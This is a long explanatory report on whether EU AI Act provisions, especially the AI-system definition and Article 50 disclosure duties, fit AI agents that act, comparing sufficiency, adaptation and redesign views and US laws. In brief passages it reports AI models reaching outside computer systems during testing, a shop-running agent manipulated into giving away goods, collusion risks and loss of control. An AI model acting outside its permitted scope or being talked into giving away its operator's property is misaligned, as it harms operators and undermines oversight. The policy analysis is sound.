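# Which AI rules written for outputs still work when AI agents take actions

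## What AI agents do and what the rules assume

An AI agent is an artificial intelligence system that plans and carries out a series of steps towards a goal by using tools, with little human involvement. A tool is any software the agent can operate, such as an email account, a database, a payment service or a command line. When legislators wrote many of today's AI rules, they had in mind systems that produce a text, an image, a score or a recommendation for a person to read. The most far-reaching of these laws is the European Union's Artificial Intelligence Act (the AI Act), which was proposed in April 2021 and entered into force in August 2024. Companies have since begun using agents in customer service, recruitment and software development, and it is unclear how many of the Act's provisions still work for these uses.

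### An answer and an action

Suppose a customer tells an online shop that a €40 kettle arrived broken. A chatbot drafts an email that apologises and promises a refund. An employee reads the draft, checks the order, pays the money through a separate system and sends the email. An agent does the whole job itself by finding the order in the shop's database, instructing the payment service to return €40 and sending the email. If the chatbot gets the sum wrong, the employee has a chance to notice before paying, whereas the agent would already have sent the wrong amount.

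The chatbot's draft is an output, something a system returns to a reader or another program. The refund and the sent email are actions because each changes something outside the system. Looking up the order uses a tool but changes nothing, so it is not an action in this sense.

The two systems are technically more similar than they look. The language model inside the agent still only produces text. Some of that text is a function call, a line in a fixed format that names a tool and the values to give it (here the payment service, the order number and the sum). Ordinary software reads the line, runs the tool and returns the result to the model, which then writes its next line. This repeats until the task is finished. An agent's action therefore begins as an output that a program reads and no person needs to read.

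The AI Act does not define the word "agent". In *AI Agents Under EU Law*, Nannini, Smith and colleagues (2026) list five features that set agents apart: they break a goal into sub-tasks, call external tools, carry out intermediate steps without approval for each one, change their surroundings, and adjust the plan based on results. *Mind the Gap* (2026) gives much the same description, based on the technical documentation of six developers, including Anthropic, Google Cloud and OpenAI. Both papers describe autonomy as a matter of degree. For Nannini and colleagues, a refund agent that needs an employee to approve every payment is still an agent, at the least autonomous end of the range.

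### A product-safety law

The AI Act treats an AI system much as older EU laws treat a toy or a lift. The maker checks the product against legal requirements before selling it, and public authorities police the market afterwards.

The provider of a system in the Act's high-risk class first states its intended purpose, meaning the use the system is meant for. The provider must then show that the system meets the requirements for that class in a conformity assessment, which it usually carries out itself. A provider that follows harmonised standards, which are officially recognised European technical standards, is presumed to comply. Once the system is in use, the provider must keep collecting information about how it works in practice. The system needs a new assessment after a substantial modification, which is roughly a change that the first assessment did not foresee and that affects compliance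 or alters the intended purpose.

Most duties fall on either the provider or the deployer, both defined in Article 3 of the Act. A provider develops an AI system or model, or has somebody develop it, and puts it on the market or into service under its own name. A deployer uses an AI system under its own authority. In the refund example, one company may supply the language model, a software firm may build the agent around it, and the shop may run it. The company is then the provider of a model, the software firm is the provider of a system, and the shop is the deployer. A shop that builds its own agent is both provider and deployer. The definition of a deployer excludes personal, non-professional use, so a private individual whose assistant books holidays and answers email is not a deployer, and nobody has the deployer's duties.

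The Act sorts systems into four tiers. It bans nine practices, including social scoring and harmful manipulation, according to the European Commission's *AI Act* overview. High-risk systems, which are used in regulated products or in listed fields such as hiring and credit, must meet the heaviest requirements. Systems that interact with people or generate synthetic content are subject to transparency duties. The remaining systems face no specific requirements, and the European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on the definition of an artificial intelligence system* (2025) put "the vast majority of systems" in this group. Separate rules cover general-purpose AI models, which can do many tasks and be built into many systems, and add duties for the most capable ones.

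These rules take effect in stages. The EU moved several of the dates in *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, which entered into force on 27 July 2026, days before the high-risk duties were due to start.

| Date | What applies from then |
|---|---|
| 2 February 2025 | The first eight prohibitions |
| 2 August 2026 | Transparency duties, including machine-readable marking of synthetic content by systems new to the market |
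| 2 December 2026 | Marking by systems already on the market before 2 August 2026; the ninth prohibition, on non-consensual intimate images and child sexual abuse material |
| 2 December 2027 | High-risk duties for systems in listed fields such as hiring |
| 2 August 2028 | High-risk duties for systems in regulated products |

According to the recitals of the Omnibus, the high-risk duties were delayed because the technical standards were late, as were the national authorities and assessment bodies that the regime depends on. Agents did not cause the delay, but it affects them, because high-risk systems already on the market when the duties begin are exempt from them unless their designs later change significantly. (Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless.) Anyone selling a recruitment agent in 2027 will therefore have a strong interest in whether a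 new underlying model or set of tools counts as a significant design change.

### Is an action an output?

All of this applies only to an "AI system", which Article 3(1) defines in terms of outputs, without using the word "action". Under the definition, an AI system is a machine-based system that has some level of autonomy, may adapt after deployment, and pursues explicit or implicit objectives. It infers from its input how to produce "outputs such as predictions, content, recommendations, or decisions", and these outputs can affect an environment, whether physical or virtual.

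In November 2025 Sergey Lagodinsky, a member of the European Parliament, asked the Commission to clarify its position on agents and warned that the Act's definition of an AI system might miss their autonomous actions (Bertuzzi, 2025, *EU Commission's preliminary views on AI agents raise legal applicability question*). *Agents and the EU Act* (2026), by the security company Netskope, quotes a lawmaker as objecting that agents "are specifically designed to perform actions", while the definition seems to focus on systems that produce outputs. The Commission at one point answered only that its risk-based rules apply "to the extent that AI agents are AI systems", without saying whether they are. By April 2026 Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner for technology, was saying that the Act covers agents, "mainly" as having elements of general-purpose AI systems (Bertuzzi, 2026). The Commission's official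 answers page, *How are AI agents addressed within the AI Act?*, calls the existing definitions "sufficient to cover AI agents" but describes the Commission's thinking as "only preliminary". Neither Virkkunen nor the page settles whether an action is an output.

There is a good case that an agent's action counts as an output under Article 3(1) of the EU AI Act, or at least that the question matters little there. The words "such as" make the list of outputs illustrative. Recital 12, the passage in the Act's preamble that explains the definition, describes autonomy as "some degree of independence of actions from human involvement", so the drafters were thinking of systems that act. Stronger support comes from the Commission's guidelines, which explain that a recommendation becomes a decision once software applies it automatically, and that a decision implies an outcome in the system's surroundings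 without human intervention. The €40 refund fits that description. The guidelines also use self-driving cars and robot arms as examples of AI systems, and count data flows and "software ecosystems" among the virtual environments that an output can influence.

An agent that issues a refund meets the definition even on a strict reading of the same guidelines, which define decisions as "conclusions or choices". On that reading, the choice to refund is the output and the transfer of money is only its consequence, but the agent has still produced an output (the function call) that influenced an environment (the shop's bank balance). Nannini and colleagues find that an agent meets every element of the definition, and they regard the clause on environments as capturing what separates agents from systems that only write.

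The text of EU law now classes agentic AI among AI systems, a small piece of evidence that commentators writing before July 2026 did not have. The Omnibus added Annex XIV, which lists the types of AI system for which outside assessment bodies can seek official designation. The last code in the list covers systems based on other emerging technologies, "including Agentic AI". This code is an administrative catch-all and does not define agentic AI.

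Lagodinsky's worry applies more strongly to later parts of the Act, where individual duties attach to outputs. One can mark a generated image as artificial, but it is much less obvious what one would mark after an agent deletes a file.

### Fixed product, stable risk, human reader

It is therefore much easier to decide whether agents fall under the Act than whether the Act suits them. Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt (2026) argue in *Regulating AI Agents* that the Act rests on unstated assumptions that hold for conventional AI, and arguably even for generative AI, but become unreliable for agents. Three of these assumptions recur throughout the Act: that the product is fixed when sold, that its risk stays stable, and that a person stands between an output and its effect.

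A check before sale makes sense if the product is finished. The definition of substantial modification also assumes a finished product, since it treats an unforeseen change as an interruption. The refund agent keeps changing. The shop may connect it to a loyalty-points database in its second week, its stored memory of past cases grows daily, and the model supplier may replace the underlying model. The drafters did expect some change, so Article 3(1) refers to adaptiveness, which Recital 12 explains as self-learning. Nannini and colleagues stretch that to cover memory and adjustment to feedback. A new tool is harder to fit under adaptiveness, because it changes what the agent can do without the agent having learned anything.

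The rules assume that risk is stable because a system's intended purpose largely fixes its tier in advance. In Nannini and colleagues' survey of common agents, one that answers customers and pays refunds is ordinarily subject to transparency duties under the Act, but it becomes high-risk if a firm integrates it into credit or insurance decisions. The code may be nearly identical in both settings. Gardhouse and colleagues add that a company that supplies a model cannot fully foresee risks that arise only once somebody has combined it with particular tools in a particular place.

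The Commission's guidelines give a typical example of a person standing between an AI system's output and its effect when they describe a recruitment system that recommends a candidate "which will be evaluated by humans". Gardhouse and colleagues argue that agents, by definition, break the assumption that such a person is there. That seems right about agents but a little too sweeping about the Act, which lists decisions among its outputs and so allows for systems that settle a matter without human review. Only particular duties in the Act assume a human reader. A label on a synthetic image protects someone who sees the image before relying on it, and instructions for use assume a deployer who reads them and can then steer the system. Where a duty doesn't assume such a reader, agents may change very little. Lawyers disagree about how much of the Act still works on this basis. Some are content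 to keep it, some look to standards and guidance to adapt it, and some want a different design.

### Six deployments and three verdicts

General claims about "agents" tend to hide how differently these premises fare from one use to the next. Six deployments, some of them typical products and some particular episodes, cover most of the range:

- A customer-service agent answers a shop's customers, looks up their orders and pays refunds.
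- A personal assistant handles one individual's email, bookings and purchases, and deals with strangers on that person's behalf.
- A recruitment agent screens CVs, ranks the candidates, schedules interviews and drafts the rejections.
- A coding agent writes software, tests it, and commits or deploys the result.
- The shop-running agent is Anthropic's model Claude, which the company put in charge of a small office vending business.
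- The models under test are AI models that reached outside computer systems while their developers were still evaluating them.

Only the recruitment agent clearly falls within a field that the Act lists as high-risk. The Act may not cover models under test, since they might not be on the market and its definition of a general-purpose AI model excludes models in research, development or prototyping before their release. Affected third parties matter most for the personal assistant, which emails and negotiates with people who neither run it nor chose to use it.

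A provision works as written if the firm it addresses can follow its ordinary wording when running such an agent, and doing so protects the people it is meant to protect. It works only if reinterpreted or supplemented when its aim still makes sense for an agent but a regulator, a standards body or the legislature must first supply an interpretation or a missing rule. It fails when full compliance would not reduce the harm, or when nobody could comply. The same scale can be applied to comparable provisions in the laws of the United States, China, South Korea and Singapore. The EU's high-risk duties do not yet apply, so there are no fines or rulings under them, and a verdict has to rest on the text and on how agents behave.

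On this scale, Article 3(1) works as written, since all six deployments involve systems that infer from their input how to produce outputs, and those outputs reach databases, bank accounts or servers. The rule on the Act's territorial reach needs more interpretation. It extends the Act to systems whose outputs people use within the EU, wherever the company is located. If a firm in Singapore runs an agent that deletes files on a server in Lyon, the damage is in the EU, but nobody there has "used" an output in the ordinary sense. The Act applies to the firm on this ground only if a regulator or court reads "output" to include the deletion and "used" to include being harmed by it.

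## Three views on whether existing rules can govern agents

The Commission and the lawyers who have most closely studied AI agents agree that the AI Act applies to them, but disagree about how much work remains. On the sufficiency view, existing rules cover agents, and regulators mainly need to enforce those rules. On the adaptation view, the duties are sound but too general to follow until standards, guidance and a few amendments explain what they require of a system that acts. On the redesign view, the Act's basic method does not fit agents, so better guidance will help only partly. People who hold these views do not use these labels, and several accept large parts of a rival view.

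### Sufficiency: enforce the law as it stands

The European Commission holds that two sets of rules apply to an agent at once, because an agent typically contains a general-purpose AI model and the interface around that model usually makes the whole an AI system. Besides meeting the transparency duties, the refund agent's provider must respect the bans on harmful manipulation and on exploiting people's vulnerabilities, which may mean building in safeguards. The abilities that make a model useful in agents can also increase the duties of the model's provider. The Commission can consider a model's autonomy and use of tools when it decides whether the model poses systemic risk, meaning a risk of serious, wide-reaching harm that comes with the most capable models. If it does, the provider must consider the model's use in agents when managing risk.

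This view rests on an argument for technology-neutral law, which regulates what a system does rather than how engineers built it. Nannini and colleagues, who themselves hold the adaptation view, think legislators deliberately defined "AI system" this way in the Act to avoid rewriting the law whenever AI architectures changed. By the Commission's account, people use "agent" loosely for several kinds of software, and its relation to the newer term "agentic AI" is still shifting, so a statutory definition could soon be out of date. Firms could also design around a definition, for instance by adding a token approval step to an otherwise autonomous product. A neutral rule also keeps attention on the person affected, since an applicant whom software unfairly rejects suffers the same harm whether the software was an agent or a simple ranking formula.

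The AI Act is also only one of the laws that apply. *AI Agents Navigating Emerging Risks and Compliance Challenges Under EU Law*, a briefing by the law firm Steptoe, lists the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) and EU cybersecurity law among the rules that already bind agents. In the United States, Desai and Riedl (2026), of the Georgia Institute of Technology, make a related argument against applying rules for human agents, such as employees and brokers, to software. They prefer to look to software engineering. According to The Regulatory Review's summary, *Regulating Agentic Artificial Intelligence*, they reason that the infrastructure connecting an AI agent to its developer already constrains the agent, arguably more tightly than the law constrains a person who acts for somebody else.

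In September 2026, the European Commission gave the firmest statement of the view that existing rules are enough. By then, AI models had reached outside computer systems during testing, and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had called for slower development so that safety research could catch up. *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough* (Soares, 2026) reports the Commission's response. A spokesperson said the EU already had "everything in place" to enforce security safeguards. The Commission added that the provider of an advanced model must assess and reduce systemic risks, including loss of control, "from the start of its large pre-training run until its retirement". Both replies were about the models that agents run on and have little bearing on an ordinary deployment such as the refund agent.

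Brando Benifei, who led the European Parliament's negotiations on the Act, also thinks the legal powers exist. He told Soares that the AI Office, the Commission's enforcement body for general-purpose models, can obtain access to models, run independent evaluations, require changes and ultimately restrict or recall a dangerous model on the EU market. He thinks the Office lacks "political backing, resources, and technical expertise". If he is right, weak control of agents would be a failure of enforcement that a new statute would not fix.

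Staff numbers give his complaint some support. *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) put the Office's evaluation unit at 36 people days before its new powers began in August. Commissioner Virkkunen gave Parliament a slightly higher figure for the AI safety unit, over 40 of more than 140 staff, according to Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office*. Gardhouse and colleagues report that the independent experts who led the drafting of the code of practice for general-purpose models had recommended 100 people for that unit, well above either figure. Gardhouse and colleagues also compare the Office with METR, a private organisation that employs 30 people to evaluate little besides the agentic risks of the most advanced models.

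Holders of this view concede a good deal. The European Commission, whose thinking is still preliminary, has issued a tender that includes work on evaluating the safety and security of agents, and says it will consider further strategies if necessary. Benifei wants more staff, but also clearer rules "to disincentivize corporate irresponsibility", which goes beyond enforcing the current text. The Act's history also complicates the argument for neutrality. Lawmakers had to add the rules for general-purpose models late in the negotiations because a scheme built around intended purposes did not suit a technology without one. Defenders can answer that the added rules have filled that gap and cover the models inside agents.

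### Adaptation: turn the duties into engineering

Nannini and colleagues accept the neutral definition and agree that the duties apply, but they object that a provider cannot build a product from a principle. They argue that earlier legal scholarship showed that agents put the Act under strain but did not tell providers what to do about it. Their paper sets out twelve steps towards compliance for companies that build agents for the EU market.

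The provider's most important step is to list the agent's external actions, the data that flows through it, the systems it connects to and the people it affects. The provider then matches each item to a law. A lawyer learns little from the agent's architecture because most agents share the same basic design. The legal position depends on the field the agent works in, the actions it takes and the people whose rights those actions affect.

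When the refund agent looks up an order, it processes personal data, so the GDPR applies on top of the AI Act. Offering the service on an online platform may bring in the Digital Services Act. A coding agent that deploys software into connected products can trigger the Cyber Resilience Act, the EU's security law for products with digital elements. Nannini and colleagues count at least nine EU instruments that providers need to plan for. Each new tool an agent gets adds a line to the inventory and may bring the agent under another law.

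AAIF's *The EU AI Act and the New Rules for Building AI Agents*, an industry paper for companies that build agents, gives similar advice and also uses the example of a refund. The payment takes seconds, but the company may later have to explain which model ran, what data it used, which policy allowed the payment and who could have stopped it. A company that waits for a complaint to consider these questions may not have recorded the answers.

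The approach relies on standards that were unfinished when the paper appeared in April 2026. Most of the drafts were still confidential, so Nannini and colleagues often had to infer a standard's contents from the article of the Act it is meant to implement. They note that the AI Office had published no guidance specifically on agents. They also concede that good engineering cannot yet make a high-risk agent meet the Act's essential requirements if its behaviour drifts in ways that nobody can trace. Supporters of the Act could argue that such agents should be kept off the market, while critics could argue that the Act is poorly suited to agents, since some drift comes with the memory and adaptation that make them useful.

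In *A pragmatic approach to regulating AI agents*, Hacker and Holweg (2026) want oversight to shift towards the orchestration layer, the program that coordinates a group of agents. Firms tend to combine several small, specialised agents because these are cheaper to build, test and reuse than one large agent. The coordinating program, often a language model, splits up a job, assigns the pieces, passes information between the agents and can pause for a person's approval. Hacker and Holweg focus on this layer because a coordinating agent has far more scope to spread a mistake than any agent it directs. For example, a shop might use one agent to read a complaint, another to check the order and a third to send the refund. Even if each agent did its task correctly, the customer could be refunded twice because the coordinator gave the refund instruction twice.

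They also ask whether widely used "base agents", which other firms adapt to many purposes, deserve a legal category of their own, much as general-purpose models have one. Several arguments favour it:

- Dealing with a risk once at its source costs less than asking every downstream firm to deal with it separately.
- The software that gives a model its tools, memory and plans may add dangers that the rules for models do not reach.
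- An agent built on a small model can escape the model rules altogether, because those rules rely partly on how much computing power went into training.
- A coding agent that installs security updates on laptops worldwide would have an enormous reach and still match none of the Act's high-risk fields.

Hacker and Holweg reply that most of the risk comes from the underlying model, whose provider may already have to manage it. They argue that a new category would burden the many small firms that build on other companies' models, and that cybersecurity and liability law already address some of the risk. They see "no major urgency" for reform and would rather amend existing law than create a separate regime.

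Their amendments are nonetheless substantial. They want minimum intervals for human review of high-risk agents. They would make explicit that a business takes on the provider's duties when it puts a general agent to a high-risk use, even in regulated products such as medical devices. Model companies would have to give that business the information it needs to comply. In contract law, they propose that a deal should not be invalid merely because no person reviewed it. They also propose a statutory list of transactions that agents may not conclude, and a "traffic light" that shows the other party how much authority an agent has. None of the six proposals deals specifically with the orchestration layer, so it remains unclear how a regulator would supervise it.

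Existing rules already contain some text to build on. In *Operationalizing the EU AI Act for Multi-Agent AI Systems*, Nugteren points out that the code of practice for general-purpose models lists collusion and poor coordination between AI systems among the tendencies that providers must evaluate. She also reads the code as requiring safeguards for groups of interacting agents. Gardhouse and colleagues read the same passages as offering such safeguards as options and leaving each provider to decide which are suitable.

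Hacker and Holweg concede that the Act, together with related laws, is workable for now, as the sufficiency view holds. They also concede to the redesign view that the case for a separate category will grow if agents become less dependent on any single model, and that the risks may eventually exceed what current legal frameworks can handle.

### Redesign: change what the law regulates

The redesign view relies heavily on cases where the same agent does well in one place and badly in another. Gardhouse and colleagues open with the shop-running agent. After a poor first attempt, Anthropic gave Claude better tools and a second AI agent as its "CEO", and its shop in the company's own offices did much better. At the headquarters of the *Wall Street Journal*, the same system lost more than $1,000, gave away a PlayStation 5 and ordered live fish. An inspector who had watched it only at Anthropic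 would have learned little about how it would perform in a newsroom full of people trying to outwit it.

Gardhouse and colleagues conclude from such cases that the Act regulates the wrong object. It attaches duties to a product, either a model or a system, whereas an agent's risk depends on its surroundings, tools and permissions. If a shop raises its refund agent's spending limit from €50 to €50,000, the potential loss grows a thousandfold, but the agent's legal category may stay the same. Recent laws in California and New York avoid part of this problem by tying their main duties to the developer. However, Gardhouse and colleagues note that these laws cover only large developers and so may miss a highly capable agent from a small company.

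They are just as critical of the Act's reliance on disclosure between companies. The model company tells the software firm about its model, the software firm tells the shop about its agent, and each is supposed to use that information to manage its share of the risk. But this information alone cannot stop a payment, so the shop may also need technical means to watch the agent and override it. Companies that make the tools, such as the payment service, generally don't count as providers of a model or a system, so the Act leaves their part mainly to private contracts. When agents from several firms interact, no single firm sees the whole exchange. The paper suggests that one body, such as the AI Office, pool the information companies already report.

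Their last objection is that regulators receive most of their information before a product goes on sale and then rely on periodic reports, which can be out of date soon after a company files them. Gardhouse and colleagues want regulators to monitor continuously how agents behave in use. In October 2025, the Europe Technology Policy Committee of the ACM, an international association of computing professionals, similarly called for continuous and dynamic oversight, though it also described the Act as a strong foundation (*Influential Policy Group Proposes Fundamental Rethinking of AI Regulation in Europe*, 2025).

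Noam Kolt, one of the three authors, makes a deeper version of the argument in his earlier *Governing AI Agents*. The law has long used incentives, monitoring and enforcement to control people who act on behalf of others. Kolt argues that these might not work on software that makes decisions nobody can interpret and acts at unprecedented speed and scale, and that governing it will therefore take new technical and legal infrastructure. Desai and Riedl, by contrast, think that software's dependence on its developer makes it easier to control than a human agent.

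The Future Society, a non-profit where Gardhouse and Oueslati work, made an earlier, milder version of the case in June 2025 in *Ahead of the Curve*, a report by Oueslati and Robin Staes-Polet. In *Governing AI Agents Under the EU AI Act*, a talk on the draft, Staes-Polet (2025) traced the duties from the model company down to the deployer. The work narrows along the way. The model company maps broad routes to harm, while the deployer may do little more than fill in a form. Staes-Polet therefore put particular responsibility on model companies, which have the most money and expertise. This position is close to adaptation because it accepts the Act's structure and divides up the work within it, whereas Oueslati and his new co-authors questioned that structure a year later. The report was pessimistic about the coming standards, however, and forecast that they "will likely fail to fully address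 risks from agents" (quoted by Nannini and colleagues).

In *The EU AI Act is Not Ready for Agents*, Gardhouse and Oueslati (2026) concede that the Act's scope is wide enough and that the difficulty is one of "regulatory fit". They ask for remedies that any supporter of adaptation would recognise, namely standards that explain human oversight, data management and accuracy for agents, and guidance from the AI Office on how far a model company must foresee the agents that others will build. They also agree with Benifei about regulators' capacity, and say that more detailed rules alone will not let regulators see how agents behave in use. They put base pay for senior technical staff at the AI Office at $52,000 to $109,000, compared with $126,000 to $175,000 at the UK's AI Security Institute. As an alternative, they would look to the tools and permissions around an agent, and to contract, tort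 and financial law, but they leave the details to future work.

### Where the views part

The three views share much common ground and differ most clearly over particular duties. One example is whether a restaurant's owner should be told that software wrote the email when a personal assistant books a table. The Act's duty to inform covers people who interact directly with an AI system, and Hacker and Holweg conclude that someone who merely receives such an email is not among them. A defender of the present text would accept this as the limit legislators chose. Someone more concerned with affected third parties would point out that it excludes a person who never chose to deal with an agent.

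A deleted file is hard to label. This matters little if labels exist to help readers judge what they read, since nobody reads a deletion. It matters much more if labels are meant to show that an AI system caused an effect, and the law would then have to require some other kind of trace.

Researchers disagree more sharply about whether an agent's purpose predicts its risk. Hacker and Holweg argue that a recruitment agent is risky because it helps decide who gets a job, just as an older ranking program did. Gardhouse and colleagues answer that new tools and settings can make an agent more dangerous even if its stated purpose stays the same. Each view can be right about some agents, but the Act has to classify all of them.

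The value of a test before sale depends on how much the agent changes afterwards. Nannini and colleagues think a provider can still comply if it anticipates changes and can trace them, so in their view the limit on compliance is technical and may shift. People who favor redesigning the rules have less trust in one-time assessments, because the tools and people around an agent change even when its code does not.

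Nobody in this debate expects a person to read every step a fast agent takes. Hacker and Holweg would schedule reviews and rely on partly automated monitoring between them, though a later review does not reverse a payment the agent has already made. Gardhouse and Oueslati also call for automated logs and alarms, but they doubt the assumption behind the Act's stop button that someone can halt an agent in time and return everything to a safe state.

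Hacker and Holweg would by default hold a business that deploys an agent to the agreements the agent makes. They cite a Canadian case in which a tribunal held Air Canada liable for its chatbot's misleading advice on fares. This rule helps a customer who has dealt with one identifiable company, but it helps less when an agent deletes a stranger's files and the model company, software firm, toolmaker and deployer can each blame the others. The think tank interface adds that because agents behave unpredictably, it is hard to prove that any of those companies could have prevented the harm.

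## Telling people that they are dealing with an AI agent

Article 50(1) of the AI Act requires providers to make sure people are told that an agent is not human. The duty covers far more agents than the high-risk rules do. Since 2 August 2026 it has applied to every system on the EU market that deals directly with people, including systems sold earlier. A provider that ignores it risks a fine of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher (for small firms, whichever is lower).

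The European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026) came out on 20 July, two weeks before the duty took effect, and explicitly cover AI agents. They are not binding, since only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the Act means, but national authorities will probably use them as a starting point.

### Who has to tell whom

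The provider must build the system so that people know they are dealing with an AI agent. If a software firm supplies the refund agent under its own name, the firm has this duty, not the shop. The shop has the duty if it builds the agent itself, or modifies another firm's agent and puts the result into service under its own name.

This matters most for the personal assistant. Its owner is exempt as a private user, but the company that makes it must still design it to tell people that it is an AI agent.

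Article 50(1) applies to AI systems "intended to interact directly with natural persons". The European Commission takes interaction to mean a two-way exchange in which a person can provide input and the system can respond. The exchange can consist of actions as well as words, it can be as short as one question and one reply, and the AI system can start it. A spam filter does not interact with people, even if they can correct its mistakes, because it only collects their feedback.

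An interaction is direct if no person relays it. When an employee consults an AI tool and then answers a customer, the customer is dealing with the employee, so Article 50(1) does not require anyone to mention the tool. The provider's duty to disclose still applies when a person could have stepped in but did not. A reply written by AI needs a disclosure unless a person has properly reviewed it and sent it as the main correspondent. It is unclear whether this exception covers someone who approves thirty of an assistant's drafts with a single click.

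Natural persons are human beings, as opposed to companies. An employee who answers the phone for a company is a natural person. Background exchanges between AI systems fall outside the duty if their outputs are not meant to reach a person.

The word "intended" is the hardest to apply to agents, because a provider may have had only the owner in mind when it built an assistant that later writes to strangers. The Commission says that a provider that cannot predict whom its agent will meet must design and instruct it to disclose that it is an AI wherever contact with a person is "reasonably likely". That rule is sensible for a general assistant, but it replaces intention with likelihood, and a court might not accept that. The problem should rarely arise when a provider advertises its assistant as able to handle correspondence, since the advertising shows the intention.

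### Obvious cases and the timing of the notice

The provider need not tell people that they are dealing with an AI system if this would be obvious to someone "reasonably well-informed, observant and circumspect". The European Commission limits this exception to cases where an average member of the likely audience would have almost no doubt that they are dealing with AI. It is not enough that most people know chatbots exist. If the audience includes children, elderly people or others who may find AI harder to recognise, the provider cannot rely on the exception, which in practice rules it out for an ordinary shop's customer-service agent. A separate exception covers systems that the law authorises for detecting or investigating crime.

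The Commission lists coding agents among the systems that Article 50(1) covers, but it accepts that professional developers know they are dealing with AI when they use a code assistant available only to such developers. A coding agent may therefore have to identify itself when it comments on a stranger's software project, even if it need not do so to the developer who runs it.

Article 50(5) requires the notice that a person is dealing with an AI to be clear and distinguishable, and to come no later than the first interaction. Each new person has their own first interaction, so if an agent phones a restaurant and the waiter hands the phone to the manager, the agent should tell the manager that it is an AI too.

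One prominent notice will usually be enough. The Commission expects reminders in riskier settings, including complaints handling and financial advice, and where people need to stay aware and in control of an agent's actions. A system must also say that it is AI when somebody asks. A sentence in the terms and conditions does not meet the duty, and neither does calling the software an "assistant". Invisible machine-readable marks do not meet it either, although they serve the separate duty to mark generated content.

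### What the guidelines add for agents

The European Commission's guidelines cover an agent if it can interact with the person instructing it, or with anyone else while it carries out a task such as making bookings, managing correspondence, concluding contracts or making purchases. This includes an agent that works behind other agents that communicate with people.

Such an agent must disclose that it is artificial and on whose behalf it is acting. It must also identify itself to the person instructing it at every new interaction and at key steps, such as when it asks for authorisation or reports back.

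The requirement to name the person behind the agent goes further than Article 50(1), which only requires telling people that they are interacting with an AI system. The addition is useful because a restaurant owner who knows that software wrote a booking email still needs to know who is coming and whom to charge if nobody comes. But its legal basis is weak, and a provider could argue that the Commission has added a duty that the legislature never adopted.

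### A customer, a stranger and a silent change

Article 50(1) works as written when a customer writes to a shop about a broken kettle and the refund agent answers. The agent deals with the customer directly, as its provider plainly intended, and the provider designed it to say at the start of the chat that it is an AI system. But the notice leaves out the agent's power to decide on the refund and pay it, which an ordinary chatbot had no need to mention. The Commission's call for reminders about an agent's actions could fill that gap.

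A smaller problem is that the shop would have no duty of its own under Article 50(1) if it bought the agent and then hid the greeting or gave the agent a human name and photograph. Consumer law may still apply to a shop that misleads its customers in this way.

The personal assistant deals with people who never chose to use it. Hacker and Holweg concluded that someone who only receives an email from an agent is not interacting with it directly. The European Commission takes the opposite view. It mentions an AI label at the top of an agent's email as suitable notice, and for phone calls it recommends a spoken statement at the beginning, since a distinctive tone alone is not enough. On this reading, the restaurant owner learns from the assistant's own message that it is an AI agent and for whom it is booking, and the assistant's owner does not have to do anything. A purely one-way message,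 such as a note that the party is running late, might still not require notice if nobody can reply to the agent.

Article 50(1) therefore works for the personal assistant only as reinterpreted in a non-binding document. The reinterpretation also has a drawback for the owner. Someone who has an assistant ask several clinics the price of a treatment may not want each clinic to have their name. The Commission does not explain whether it would be enough for the assistant to say that it is acting "on behalf of a patient".

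In the remaining case, the agent never communicates with the person. Suppose an airline uses an agent to rearrange bookings after a storm. The agent moves a passenger to a later flight, and the airline's ordinary email system sends a standard confirmation. The passenger has no way to give the agent input, so there is no two-way exchange, and the email system is too simple to count as AI. The agent has to identify itself to whoever instructed it, but that is the airline, which already knows it is using an agent. The passenger learns that the flight has changed but not that an agent chose the new one.

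One could try to read "interact" broadly, since the Commission counts actions that prompt a human response. If the passenger objects and the agent handles the objection, an interaction begins, but only after the change. Other rules cover part of the gap. Under Article 26(11), companies that use certain high-risk systems to make or assist decisions about people must inform those people. From December 2027, this should help a job applicant rejected by an AI recruitment agent, but rearranging flights is not a high-risk use. The GDPR requires notice of some fully automated decisions with legal or similarly serious effects, but a later flight may not be serious enough.

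A provider can comply fully with Article 50(1) and still leave the passenger uninformed, so the provision fails in this case if the test is whether the affected person finds out. But the Commission describes its purpose as helping people judge a system's outputs and avoid relying on them too much, and this passenger had no conversation with the system to rely on. A passenger who wants to contest the change needs a duty that applies to the change itself.

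### What triggers disclosure in the United States

American disclosure laws mostly have narrower triggers than direct interaction with an AI. California, Utah and Maine each set a different trigger for online or consumer dealings, and federal rules cover phone calls that use an artificial voice.

| Law | What triggers it | Whom it protects |
|---|---|---|
| California's bot law (2018) | Using a bot online with intent to mislead someone about its artificial identity, in order to deceive them in a sale or an election | People in California |
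| Utah's AI disclosure law (2024, amended 2025) | A clear question from a consumer, or the start of a high-risk interaction in a licensed profession | Mainly consumers |
| Maine's chatbot law (2025) | A risk that a reasonable consumer will take the software for a human being | Consumers |
| Federal rules on artificial-voice calls | The use of an artificial voice | The person called |

A shop whose refund agent never mentions that it is software breaks California's law only if the shop means to deceive the customer, and a person who discloses the bot is not liable. Utah's general rule requires disclosure only if the consumer asks. Maine's law is the closest to Article 50(1), because it depends on what a reasonable person would believe and does not require proof of intent.

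The lawmakers behind these state laws mostly had in mind a business using a bot to deal with customers. When a customer's AI assistant emails a restaurant, the person who may be fooled works for the business. The consumer rules in Utah and Maine do not protect that employee, and California's law would do so only if the customer set out to deceive. Article 50(1) protects the employee because it covers any natural person, not only consumers.

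In February 2024 the US Federal Communications Commission ruled that AI-generated voices count as artificial voices under the Telephone Consumer Protection Act of 1991. A caller therefore generally needs prior consent to use one in a call to a mobile or home number, and the message must state at the start who is responsible for the call. It does not have to say that the voice is AI. By contrast, the text of Article 50(1) by itself requires that people be informed that they are dealing with an AI, but not who is responsible for it.

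### Websites and the Amazon case

An agent that shops online may never interact with a human being other than its owner. It loads pages and presses buttons on a site run by a company's web server, and a server is not a "natural person" under any reading of the term. If an employee of the retailer joins a chat, the agent must identify itself as an AI to that employee, but not to the retailer as a company.

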